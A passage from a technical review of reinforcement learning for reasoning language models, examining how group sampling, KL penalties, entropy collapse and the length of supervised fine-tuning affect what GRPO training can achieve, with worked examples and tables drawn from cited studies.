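The spread of rewards inside a group has a similar formula. If a share s of the rollouts succeeds, the variance of the rewards is s(1 − s). The average of s is p, and the average of s² is p² + p(1 − p)/G. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected reward variance = p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G.

With eight rollouts, the two formulas give:

| p | Mixed groups | Expected reward variance |
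|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.219 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.164 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.079 |
| 0.083 | 50% | 0.067 |
| 0.02 | 15% | 0.017 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.001 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) puts the threshold for groups of eight at p = 0.083, because below it most groups carry no signal. Most groups also carry no signal above p = 0.917, but there the model has little left to learn about the problem.

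Aphale and Liu also prove that the expected reward variance limits the average squared size of the update. Their proof leaves out standard GRPO's division of advantages by their standard deviation. That division gives the advantages in every mixed group a variance of 1, so the share of mixed groups is the better guide to how much standard GRPO can learn. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the reward variance by 64% but the number of mixed groups by only 43%.

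Larger groups lower the threshold, to 0.042 with 16 rollouts and 0.021 with 32, but they take proportionally more compute. At p = 0.01, a single group of 32 has a 28% chance of being mixed. Splitting the same 32 rollouts into four groups of eight would produce 0.31 mixed groups on average, but the model wouldn't succeed more often.

### Equal accuracy, unequal signal

These formulas apply to one problem at a time, so a model's average accuracy doesn't determine how many of its groups are mixed. The imaginary even model from the earlier explanation of best-of-n selection solves each problem half the time, and 99% of its groups are mixed. The all-or-nothing model also has an average accuracy of 50%, but it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. None of its groups are mixed, so GRPO can't improve it.

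For the same reason, comparing the 0.083 threshold with an average can be misleading, as Aphale and Liu do with benchmark averages. A model with p = 0.2 on every problem has mixed groups 83% of the time. A model with p = 0.8 on a quarter of the problems and 0 on the rest also averages 0.2, well above the threshold, but only 21% of its groups are mixed.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one fine-tuned on 100,000 solutions that followed varied sequences of reasoning steps and the other on 100,000 that followed similar ones. Before any reinforcement learning, each model answered 64 mathematics problems eight times. The model trained on varied solutions gave both right and wrong answers on 35 problems and the other did so on 30, even though the first was slightly less accurate on average. A difference of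 five problems could easily be chance, but it suggests that the more accurate model doesn't always give reinforcement learning more to learn from.

As with pass@k, variety of method matters here only through its effect on success rates. Suppose method A solves half of a benchmark's problems and method B solves the other half. A model that always uses A is the all-or-nothing model, and it stays at 50%. A model that chooses between A and B at random also starts at 50%, but it has mixed groups on every problem, so GRPO can train it to choose the right method for each one, and it could reach 100%. If A and B solved exactly the same problems, a model that used only A could score as high as one that used both.

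### Which of several good answers survives

Reinforcement learning can also remove variety that the starting model had. Dang and colleagues study this in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks from a fixed list of actions and receives a reward for each pick. Several good actions give a reward of 1, and one bad action gives 0. Each action stands for a whole strategy. They analyse GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that multiplies each update by the reward. They prove that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, both algorithms eventually put all the probability on one good action.

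This happens because a learner samples, and so reinforces, its most likely good action more often than the others. Suppose three good actions start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and one bad action starts with 0.3. A typical group of eight samples might contain the first action four times, the other good actions once each, and the bad action twice. Every success has an advantage of +0.58, so the first action receives four times as much reinforcement as either of the other good actions. A softmax turns each action's score, or logit, into a probability. If each unit of advantage changes the logit by 0.1, the probabilities after this update are about 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, so the first action gains almost all the probability that the bad action loses.

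Even if the good actions start out equal, chance soon puts one ahead, and its lead then tends to grow. However, the theorem describes training that never ends and doesn't give the speed of the collapse. GRPO makes no update when every rollout in a group succeeds, so updates in this example become rare once the bad action has almost disappeared. A real training run could stop well before the collapse is complete.

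With a KL penalty that compares the learner with its starting point, the result is different. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE converges, the proportions among the good actions are the same as at the start. We can calculate where it converges by multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescaling so that they add up to 1:

| Penalty | First good action | Second | Third | Bad action |
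|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| β close to 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| No penalty, if the first action wins | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The good actions keep their ratio of 5 to 1 to 1 however weak the penalty is. With no penalty, every split among them earns the same reward, so the objective gives no reason to preserve the less common ones. Kruszewski and colleagues relied on the same distinction when they trained theorem provers to keep their alternative proofs. However, the proof for the penalized case covers only REINFORCE, and many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

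Training does not restore a good action that the starting model has nearly lost, with or without the penalty. If an action starts with a thousandth of the total probability of all good actions, it keeps that share with the penalty and will probably vanish without it.

Dang and colleagues conclude that a diverse starting model is critical for reinforcement learning to generalize. The bandit doesn't show this. All its good actions give the same reward, so a learner that has collapsed onto one of them gets as much reward as a learner that uses them all. The bandit also has only one problem, so it can't test generalization.

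Unlike the bandit, a language model uses the same parameters for many problems, so collapsing onto one method can make it fail on problems it sometimes solved before. Suppose method A solves 80% of problems, method B solves the other 20%, and a model uses each half the time because it can't tell which kind of problem it has. Its accuracy is 50%. Training on all the problems will push it towards A, which succeeds more often, until it uses A every time and scores 80%. Its success rate on the problems that need B will then have fallen from 50% to zero, and GRPO will get no signal from them. Shared parameters can also help, for example if success with a rare method on an easy problem makes the model more likely to try that method on a hard one.

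### The cost of finding a rare answer

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit on how far better algorithms than GRPO could get around the need for a good starting model. The bound applies to every algorithm in a broad class, including those that deliberately explore.

They compare the starting model with a target, the model whose reward minus a KL penalty is highest. For each answer, they divide the target's probability by the starting model's. The largest of these ratios is the *coverage coefficient*, C. If the target writes a certain proof half the time and the starting model writes it once in 100,000 attempts, C is at least 50,000. A single answer that the starting model gives far less often than the target makes C large, so C is a stricter measure than the coverage profile of Chen and colleagues, which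 counts how many of an expert's answers have a large ratio.

In simplified form, the number of samples that an algorithm must draw is at least of the order of

min(C, exp(R/β)),

where R is the maximum reward and β is again the strength of the penalty. The second term appears because the penalty limits how far the target can move from the starting model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, for instance, the target can make any answer at most about 22,000 times more likely.

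The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. An algorithm can find the answer by sampling from the starting model, which takes about C attempts. It can also search for parameter settings that make the answer common, but it has no information about which settings to try, and the number to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The only other option is to collect about as many rewards as there are possible answers.

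The bound concerns computation, and poor coverage doesn't necessarily mean an algorithm needs many rewards. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws a number of samples proportional to C but requests rewards for only some of them. In its first phase, it scores a pair of answers only if the pair would add enough information to that from earlier pairs. In its second, it scores two answers per round but may draw many samples to choose one of them. The number of rewards it needs doesn't grow with C. This saves a lot of work when each reward requires a human judge or a slow proof check, but it matters less when rewards are easy to compute, as when a program compares a final answer with a known result.

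Several assumptions separate this result from ordinary training:

- Training adjusts only one linear layer on top of fixed features, roughly like a language model in which only the last layer can change.
- The algorithm can discover answers only by sampling them from the model.
- The objective includes a KL penalty.
- The bound describes the worst case, in which nothing the algorithm has already seen points towards the hidden answer.

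The last assumption is the least realistic. Solutions to hard problems usually share steps with solutions to easier ones, so training on the easier problems can make solutions to the hard ones less rare.

Exploring one step at a time can also reduce the amount of sampling needed. Suppose a solution requires twenty decisions and the starting model gets each right half the time. It writes the whole solution about once in a million attempts, but doubling the probability of the right choice at each decision would make that choice certain. With further assumptions about the target, Foster and colleagues prove that the sampling needed by an algorithm that explores token by token can depend on the ratio for single tokens instead of the ratio for whole answers.

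Variety improves coverage, which means lowering C, only if it makes the answers that the target favours more likely. A model that already gives the target's answer every time has a C of 1 despite having no variety, and a model that writes varied nonsense has very poor coverage.

### The entropy law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, looked for a limit in training runs. They trained eleven pretrained models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming with no KL penalty. In each round, they sampled eight rollouts for each of 512 problems and discarded the problems whose rollouts all earned the same reward. Every four rounds, they recorded the model's policy entropy H and its accuracy R on separate test problems.

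Entropy fell quickly and accuracy rose quickly, and then both levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The relationship in each run closely followed the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

with a and b fitted to that run. Two numbers were enough to describe more than 200 measurements. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

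When the entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the curve ends at R = b − a. Cui and colleagues call this the ceiling. For example, with the invented values a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the curve gives:

| Entropy (nats) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 31% | 43% | 47% | 50% |

The ceiling in the law, b − a, doesn't depend on a model's initial entropy, although Aphale and Liu cite the law as evidence that it does. Two models that start on the curve above at entropies of 0.5 and 0.2 would both end at 50%. The first would gain 19 points and the second only 7, because the second starts out more accurate.

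We can rewrite the ceiling as R₀ + a(exp(H₀) − 1), where R₀ and H₀ are the accuracy and entropy at the start. If two models have the same starting accuracy and the same a, the one with more starting entropy has the higher ceiling. But Cui and colleagues found that a and b changed steadily with model size and also depended on the training data. We can't use the curve from a model's own run to work out what would have happened if that model had started with more entropy.

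The fit also doesn't show that falling entropy causes the plateau. A model that learns which answers are right becomes more certain of them, so accuracy would rise as entropy fell even if entropy had no influence on learning. Both might level off because the model has learned what it can from those problems.

Low entropy could plausibly slow learning, however. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which policy entropy limits the size of the update. In a softmax, the gradient on a sampled token's logit is the advantage multiplied by one minus the token's probability. The gradient is therefore half the advantage at a probability of 0.5, but only a hundredth of it at 0.99. As a result, a nearly certain model changes very little at each step, even when its rollouts earn different rewards.

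### Changing the entropy during training

The best way to separate these explanations is to keep entropy high and see whether the same starting model ends up performing better. Cui and colleagues first showed that entropy falls when the actions a model already favours have the higher advantages, and rises when rare actions do. In their runs, the favoured actions kept having the higher advantages, so entropy kept falling. Their derivation gives every action its own parameter, as in the bandit, but *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) extends the analysis to models without that property.

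They then developed KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, reports that when entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. Qwen2.5-32B scored 36.8% on the 2024 AIME after training with KL-Cov, compared with 21.8% after training with GRPO. Across seven benchmarks, KL-Cov's average lead was 6.4 points with this model, but only 2 points with the 7-billion-parameter model.

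The ceiling therefore depends on how developers train the model, particularly on whether they control its entropy, and is not fixed by the starting model. Cui and colleagues found the same curve with three algorithms, but none of those runs controlled entropy. They also attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning, and they caution that the law may not be universal, since other teams have seen different patterns with other models or training data.

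Other experiments link the plateau to lost entropy. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that GRPO's test score stopped improving after about 175 steps, around when its entropy ran out. A run using a method that kept entropy stable continued to improve. The timing fits the idea that a model with no entropy left has nothing new to sample, although the entropy-control method also changes the updates in other ways.

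In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy dipped sharply, recovered, and then stayed near that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended above that of a run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then stalled. A model can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy, although such a loss is common.

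Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy. Each correlation would be −1 if a single curve of the kind that Cui and colleagues fitted described all the measurements. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks and 0.63 on the instruction-following test IFEval. Entropy alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, though this doesn't contradict the original fits, which cover only training without entropy control. *PaperGuide* (2026), which trained small models to read research papers using tools, also found that the proposed link between entropy and accuracy didn't hold. Part of the uncertainty in such tasks comes from what the tools return, and that part doesn't show that the model is exploring.

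Entropy can even point the wrong way about how much signal GRPO will get. Aphale and Liu analyse a simple case in which one choice is correct, with probability p, and the rest of the probability is spread over wrong choices. The entropy is then

H = H₂(p) + (1 − p) × H_wrong,

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and H_wrong is the entropy among the wrong choices. Suppose p rises from 0.02 to 0.1, which increases the share of mixed groups from 15% to 57%. If there are two equally likely wrong choices, entropy rises too, from 0.78 to 0.95 nats. If there are a thousand, it falls from 6.87 to 6.54. Higher entropy therefore goes with more mixed groups only when the model's mistakes are concentrated on a few alternatives.

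## Does diversity before reinforcement learning predict performance after it?

A direct test is to fine-tune many copies of a model in different ways, measure each copy's diversity and accuracy, train them all with the same reinforcement learning, and compare their final accuracy. If diversity matters independently of accuracy, it should predict final accuracy better than starting accuracy does, and it should predict which of several equally accurate models will end up more accurate. Several teams have run experiments like this, though only some measured diversity.

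### Pass@1 and pass@64 as predictors

The largest set of experiments is in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. Most of their results concern the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. They fine-tuned copies of each on worked solutions to maths problems, varying the amount of data and the number of epochs in some experiments and the kind of solution (shortest, longest, a random sample or a mixture) in others. They measured accuracy on seven maths benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

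Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the highest pass@1 for reinforcement learning, but Kang and colleagues found that this checkpoint doesn't always perform best afterward. When they trained Mistral repeatedly on the same data, its pass@1 kept rising for four epochs, but more than two epochs didn't improve its accuracy after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions raised pass@1 faster than training on random ones, but the resulting models were clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Some repetition still helped. With the same compute, two epochs on half of the data usually beat one epoch on all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

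To find a better predictor, they then tried pass@64 and the loss on held-out solutions. The table gives the rank correlation between the final accuracy predicted by each measure and the actual final accuracy. A value of 1 means the predicted order of the models is exactly right, and 0 means it is unrelated to the actual order.

| Model | What varied in SFT | Fine-tuned models | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
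|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Amount of data, epochs | 16 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Amount of data, epochs | 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | Kind of solution | 17 | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Kind of solution | 12 | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

The last two rows omit held-out loss because it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of solution. A model trained on short solutions will predict long ones poorly, however good it is at mathematics. Where the comparison is fair, a high loss is a warning sign. With more epochs of training, the loss eventually rose sharply while pass@1 was still improving, much as it did for the GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K.

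Pass@64 is a better predictor than pass@1 in every row, but each row covers only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. The much larger total includes repeated reinforcement learning runs from the same starting models. Each of the last two rows is also an average over three groups of models with similar training budgets. The 12 Mistral models average four per group, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

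A measure can rank models well but predict their scores poorly. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the models and used it to predict the final accuracy of the other half. For Mistral models trained with different data and numbers of epochs, held-out loss accounted for 79% of the variation in final accuracy, pass@64 for 57%, and pass@1 for 29%.

They left a third model, Qwen3-4B-Base, out of these tables. Giving it more SFT examples raised its pass@1 substantially but didn't change its accuracy after reinforcement learning. The final model did get worse when they repeated the SFT data for more epochs, and better when they used a mixture of the longest and shortest solutions. But they present these runs only as illustrations and don't report how well pass@64 predicts their results. The high correlations therefore come from the two models on which the choice of SFT mattered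 more consistently.

### Does pass@64 measure diversity or ability?

Kang and colleagues tried pass@64 because GRPO makes progress on a problem only if the model sometimes solves it. Their own settings make the connection very close. They sampled 16 rollouts per problem and went through the problems three times, so each model attempted each training problem 48 times. If the success rate p stayed constant, the chance of seeing at least one success during training would be almost the same as pass@64:

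| p | At least one success in 48 rollouts | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 38% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 6% |

They calculated pass@64 on the benchmarks rather than the training problems, but a model that occasionally solves problems from one set will probably occasionally solve problems from the other.

This would make pass@64 a good predictor regardless of why it is high. One model may have a high pass@64 because it tries several methods on each problem, and another because it knows more mathematics. The models in these experiments probably did differ in what they knew, since their SFT budgets ranged from under 2 billion to 20 billion tokens. Pass@64 still ranked the models well within each budget group, but the kinds of solution they trained on also differed in content. A model can learn little mathematics from problems like one of the shortest examples, which asks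 for the chance of snow on the next 1 January, given that the chance of snow on 1 January is 1/20.

Kang and colleagues' results show that pass@1 leaves out information that matters for reinforcement learning, about problems the model solves only occasionally. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because they didn't measure entropy or count different answers or methods, and pass@64, like any pass@k, depends only on success rates.

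Aphale and Liu make a different criticism of pass@k, citing work by Marius Dragoi and colleagues. When k is large, pass@k measures whether a model can ever solve a problem, but not how reliably. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a pass@64 of 99.9%, almost the same as one it always solves. But with GRPO, the model can learn a lot from the first problem and nothing from the second.

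### Longer fine-tuning on programming problems

To isolate the effect of SFT length, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight rollouts per problem, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. They tested the models on 40 problems from HumanEval+, drawing 128 answers per problem before and after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they also drew 20 answers per problem every 50 steps and recorded the highest pass@10.

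| SFT epochs | Entropy (nats) | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Peak pass@10 during RL (20 answers) | Pass@10 before → after RL (128 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 93.2% | 80.6% | 66.3% → 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 90.1% | 75.0% | 66.0% → 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 90.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% → 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 90.2% | 60.8% | 67.5% → 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 89.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% → 55.3% |

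Longer SFT raised pass@1 slightly but lowered peak pass@10 by more than 32 points. Across the 15 runs, after adjusting for differences between seeds, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of +0.69 with starting entropy and −0.75 with starting pass@1. Kang and colleagues found a positive correlation for pass@1, probably because their models had learned from very different amounts and kinds of data, whereas these five checkpoints had all seen the same 5,000 problems and their pass@1 differed by less than four points.

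The number of SFT epochs predicts peak pass@10 better than entropy does here. Averaged over seeds, peak pass@10 falls with each increase in epochs, giving a rank correlation of −1. The rank correlation with entropy is 0.7, because entropy rises at 3.8 epochs while peak pass@10 keeps falling. Any other quantity that only rises or only falls during SFT would predict the outcome as well as the number of epochs does.

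The entropy measurement is also very narrow. Aphale and Liu gave the model only the prompt and recorded its uncertainty about the first token of the answer. SFT had taught the model to write its reasoning and then its code in a fixed format, so this number may mostly reflect how sure the model was about how to begin. It is weak evidence of whether the model would try different algorithms.

Pass@64 varies little across the checkpoints, from 89.7% to 93.2%. Aphale and Liu conclude that the checkpoints could solve about the same problems but differed in how reliably they solved them. However, the later checkpoints were more reliable before reinforcement learning, with higher pass@1, so a lower initial success rate doesn't explain their disadvantage.

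The most serious problem is that the two sets of measurements disagree. With 128 answers per problem, the gap between the first and last checkpoints after reinforcement learning is only 4.4 points, not 32. That is less than two of the 40 problems, and the best starting point is 1.9 epochs. Comparing a peak with a final score doesn't explain the discrepancy, because in one seed's 20-answer tests the first checkpoint stayed within 5% of its 82.4% peak until the end of training, when the last checkpoint scored 33.1%. The number of answers shouldn't shift the average much either, since both tests use an unbiased estimate of pass@10. In the 128-answer tests, all five checkpoints had a lower pass@10 after reinforcement learning than before it. Longer SFT still went with bigger losses, but the smaller gap makes this a much weaker result.

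The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. Aphale and Liu argue that the last checkpoint's rollouts became so alike that GRPO had nothing to learn from. In one seed, its pass@1 fell to 8.5% by step 50 and to 2% by step 200, well below the 8.3% at which half of the groups of eight are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers. But applying their formula to these averages gives 81% mixed groups at the start and 51% at step 50. A shortage of mixed groups can explain why the model didn't recover, but not the initial fall, which happened while most groups still carried a signal. Aphale and Liu attribute the later decline to optimizer momentum and weight decay, but they didn't test this.

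Two attempted repairs did not support the mechanism either. Adding a KL penalty lowered peak pass@10 for both the first checkpoint (from 82.4% to 68.4%) and the last (from 52.7% to 46.1%). Label smoothing, which trains the model to spread a little probability over its whole vocabulary, raised the last checkpoint's entropy and more than tripled its pass@1, to 60%. At that success rate, about 98% of groups should contain both correct and incorrect answers, yet peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning was only 21.4%, the worst result. Aphale and Liu explain that the added entropy went to arbitrary tokens instead of plausible alternatives, but that should have lowered the model's accuracy, and its pass@1 rose. These were single runs, and something other than a lack of variety seems to have hurt their performance.

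The same experiment on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B produced no reversal. Entropy fell from 0.399 after one epoch to 0.185 after 5.8 epochs, a larger proportional drop than in Qwen. Yet pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 84.1% starting from the first checkpoint and 87.5% starting from the last. This model's pass@1 was at least 35% throughout, so Aphale and Liu argue that it was too accurate to run out of mixed groups. The result is consistent with their explanation, and the large loss of entropy did not visibly harm a model that was already fairly good at the task.

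### A loss of plasticity

A rival explanation is that long SFT reduces a network's *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning new things. Earlier work on reinforcement learning found that networks can lose plasticity after long training. A model with low plasticity could sample varied rollouts, receive a useful signal, and still improve little.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, make this argument from experiments with EvoLM-4B, a model whose pretraining data excluded the benchmarks. They compared a lightly fine-tuned checkpoint, one trained for 2 epochs, and one trained for 32:

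| Starting model | Entropy | MATH-500, one sample | Extra gain from several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

After 32 epochs the model had about the same single-answer accuracy as after 2, but it had lost nearly all its entropy and gained less from extra samples. It also gained less from reinforcement learning, which raised its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 11.8% to 17.5%, compared with 10.8% to 20.0% for the 2-epoch model. This is one of the better comparisons because the starting accuracies are close and the researchers measured diversity in two ways. The two measures don't fully agree, since the lightly trained model had the most entropy but the 2-epoch model gained more from extra samples.

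Lost diversity would explain the results so far as well as lost plasticity would. The evidence for lost plasticity comes from the updates during reinforcement learning. The 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch model, but its weights moved less and its reward rose less. If lost diversity had made its rollouts nearly always earn the same reward, the gradients should have been small. The model was apparently receiving a signal that it couldn't use, possibly because successive updates pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out. Liu and colleagues also found that a small number of weights had moved very far from their pretrained values during the long SFT, and that reinforcement learning did little to bring them back.

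Their remedy, which they call Rejuvenation, has two steps. First, they average the over-trained model's weights with those of the pretrained model, half and half. Then they find the neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfident predictions and reset them to their pretrained values. The table gives the average of the models' maths scores and their scores on general science and knowledge tests:

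| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 epochs, weights averaged | not given | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs, weights averaged and neurons reset | 5.4% | 17.5% |

The repaired model started with the lowest accuracy and finished with the highest, which is further evidence against choosing a starting model by pass@1. Most of the improvement came from averaging. Resetting neurons added half a point at the best setting, but resetting half as many gave 16.7% and resetting four times as many gave 15.6%, both below the result without any reset. The damage from long SFT was also less clear for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on customer-service tasks. The over-trained model ended up eight points worse on retail tasks but almost four points better on airline tasks.

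Averaging the weights with the pretrained model's undoes part of the weight change, but according to Liu and colleagues it also restores most of the lost entropy, so this remedy doesn't show which explanation is right. Dang and colleagues used similar averaging to recover pass@k. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to restore variety without changing the weights, or undo the weight change without restoring variety.

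*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports a smaller experiment with the same ambiguity. Its models learned to navigate simulated software by clicking on icons, and received between one and five epochs of SFT before reinforcement learning. The one-epoch model started reinforcement learning with the lowest reward and finished with the highest. The paper attributes this to the model's greater diversity and plasticity, but doesn't test the two separately.

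### When different starting points end up level

In some experiments, very different starting models reach similar performance after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the starting model didn't limit what reinforcement learning could achieve.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned the small model OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of GSM8K's training data. In all but one version, they inserted errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, into 10% to 100% of the solutions. All scores are pass@2. After SFT, the model scored 43.6% with the correct data and averaged 13.8% with fully corrupted data. After GRPO, models from every level of corruption averaged about 60%. The worst model was almost never right before reinforcement learning, but it finished within two points of the model trained on correct data.

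The recovery is less surprising given that the most damaging kind of corruption left the reasoning correct and changed only the final answer. A model trained on such examples may still reason correctly, in which case reinforcement learning only has to correct the final answer. Pass@1 would then badly underestimate the model's ability.

Misra and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, whether they used pass@1 or pass@32. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but the final scores were so close together that there was almost no variation to predict. Misra and colleagues also trained for 40,000 steps, until accuracy stopped rising, so models that started slowly had time to catch up. They measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the 361 models differed in diversity. The models had all trained on nearly the same texts for the same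 number of epochs, so they may have lost about the same amount of diversity.

Changing the SFT more drastically did make a difference. Without any SFT, GRPO reached 35.0%. After SFT on just eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums, it reached 69.3%, nearly nine points higher than after SFT on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions. Eight examples with correct sums gave only 60.9%. There's no obvious reason why wrong sums would work better, so some of that difference is probably chance. But nearly all the other small sets of sums, right or wrong, also led to higher scores than any of the 361 larger sets. Misra and colleagues suggest that more SFT on detailed solutions restricts what the model explores later. That fits harm from lost diversity and harm from lost plasticity equally well.

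Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, saw starting points converge in a model that can zoom in on images and run code. They built three SFT datasets whose tool-using examples called tools once, two or three times, or at least four times. The results, averaged over five benchmarks, were:

| Tool calls per example in SFT | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy before RL, tools disabled | Accuracy after RL | Answers that used a tool after RL |
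|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% | 75% |
| 2–3 | 47.4% | 62.1% | 67.7% | 21% |
| 4 or more | 43.5% | 63.5% | 66.2% | 5% |

With tools disabled, the models that started far behind were slightly more accurate than the first model. They had started behind because they had learned to use tools badly, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy largely by teaching them to stop using tools. The models ended with equal accuracy, but one used tools in most of its answers and another used them in almost none.

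Hu and colleagues also give an idealized theory of reinforcement learning in which the chance A of answering a question correctly grows at the rate A(1 − A). Under this theory, a model that starts ahead on a question stays ahead, and diversity matters only in that every possible answer must start with a nonzero probability. Their runs didn't match the theory. If we treat the benchmarks as a single question, the theory implies that in the time the first model took to go from 59.3% to 67.7%, the third would have gone from 43.5% to about 52%, but it reached 66.2%. The theory treats each question separately, while a real model that learns to avoid a bad habit on one question can avoid it on all of them.

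The choice of SFT data still mattered. From the examples with four or more calls, Hu and colleagues kept the 16% with the most reasoning before each call and trained on those for four epochs instead of one. Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A random subset with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths gave 68.4%. Repeated training on a much smaller dataset thus produced a better final model, but the researchers measured accuracy and tool use, not diversity.

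Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, did measure entropy, and their results count against it as a predictor. They used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B two skills, recalling facts about invented people and reading new facts from the prompt. Reinforcement learning then trained it on questions that needed both. They started reinforcement learning from four SFT checkpoints:

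| SFT steps | Training loss | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | About as good |

By 4,000 steps the model had almost memorized its training data, and between the last two checkpoints its average entropy on the test questions fell from 0.129 to 0.071. Accuracy after reinforcement learning didn't fall. This may be because the SFT and reinforcement learning tasks were different. A model can learn to give nearly the same answer to a simple question every time and still vary how it combines those answers.

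The same paper compares models that started at similar accuracy. Some had learned the two skills separately, and others had trained directly on 10% or 20% of the combined questions. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the accuracy of the models that had learned the skills separately and barely improved the others. The model trained on 10% of the combined questions had an entropy of 0.089, higher than the 0.071 of the two-skill model after 4,000 steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the difference came from which skills the models had, and that a model that starts out confident can still learn well.

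### Causes that these correlations can't separate

Only three of these teams recorded entropy before reinforcement learning: Aphale and Liu, Liu and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues. Low entropy went with worse results in Qwen2.5-Coder and EvoLM, and did no clear harm in DeepSeek-Coder or in the model trained on invented biographies. Even where the correlation holds, several other things could be responsible:

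- A starting model may know more. It will then solve more problems occasionally, which raises both its pass@64 and its accuracy after reinforcement learning, even if its answers are no more varied.
- Long SFT moves the weights far from their pretrained values, which may make the model hard to train whatever it samples.
- SFT teaches the format in which the model must answer. In the experiments on OLMo-2-1B, learning the format from eight examples made far more difference than corrupting thousands of solutions.
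- Low entropy may do harm only where a model has become confidently wrong.
- The same reinforcement learning settings may suit one starting model and not another. A learning rate that works after one epoch of SFT might destabilize a model after six, which would fit the sudden fall in Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy.
- A short run favours models that learn quickly. Aphale and Liu trained for 400 steps, and Misra and colleagues for a hundred times as many.

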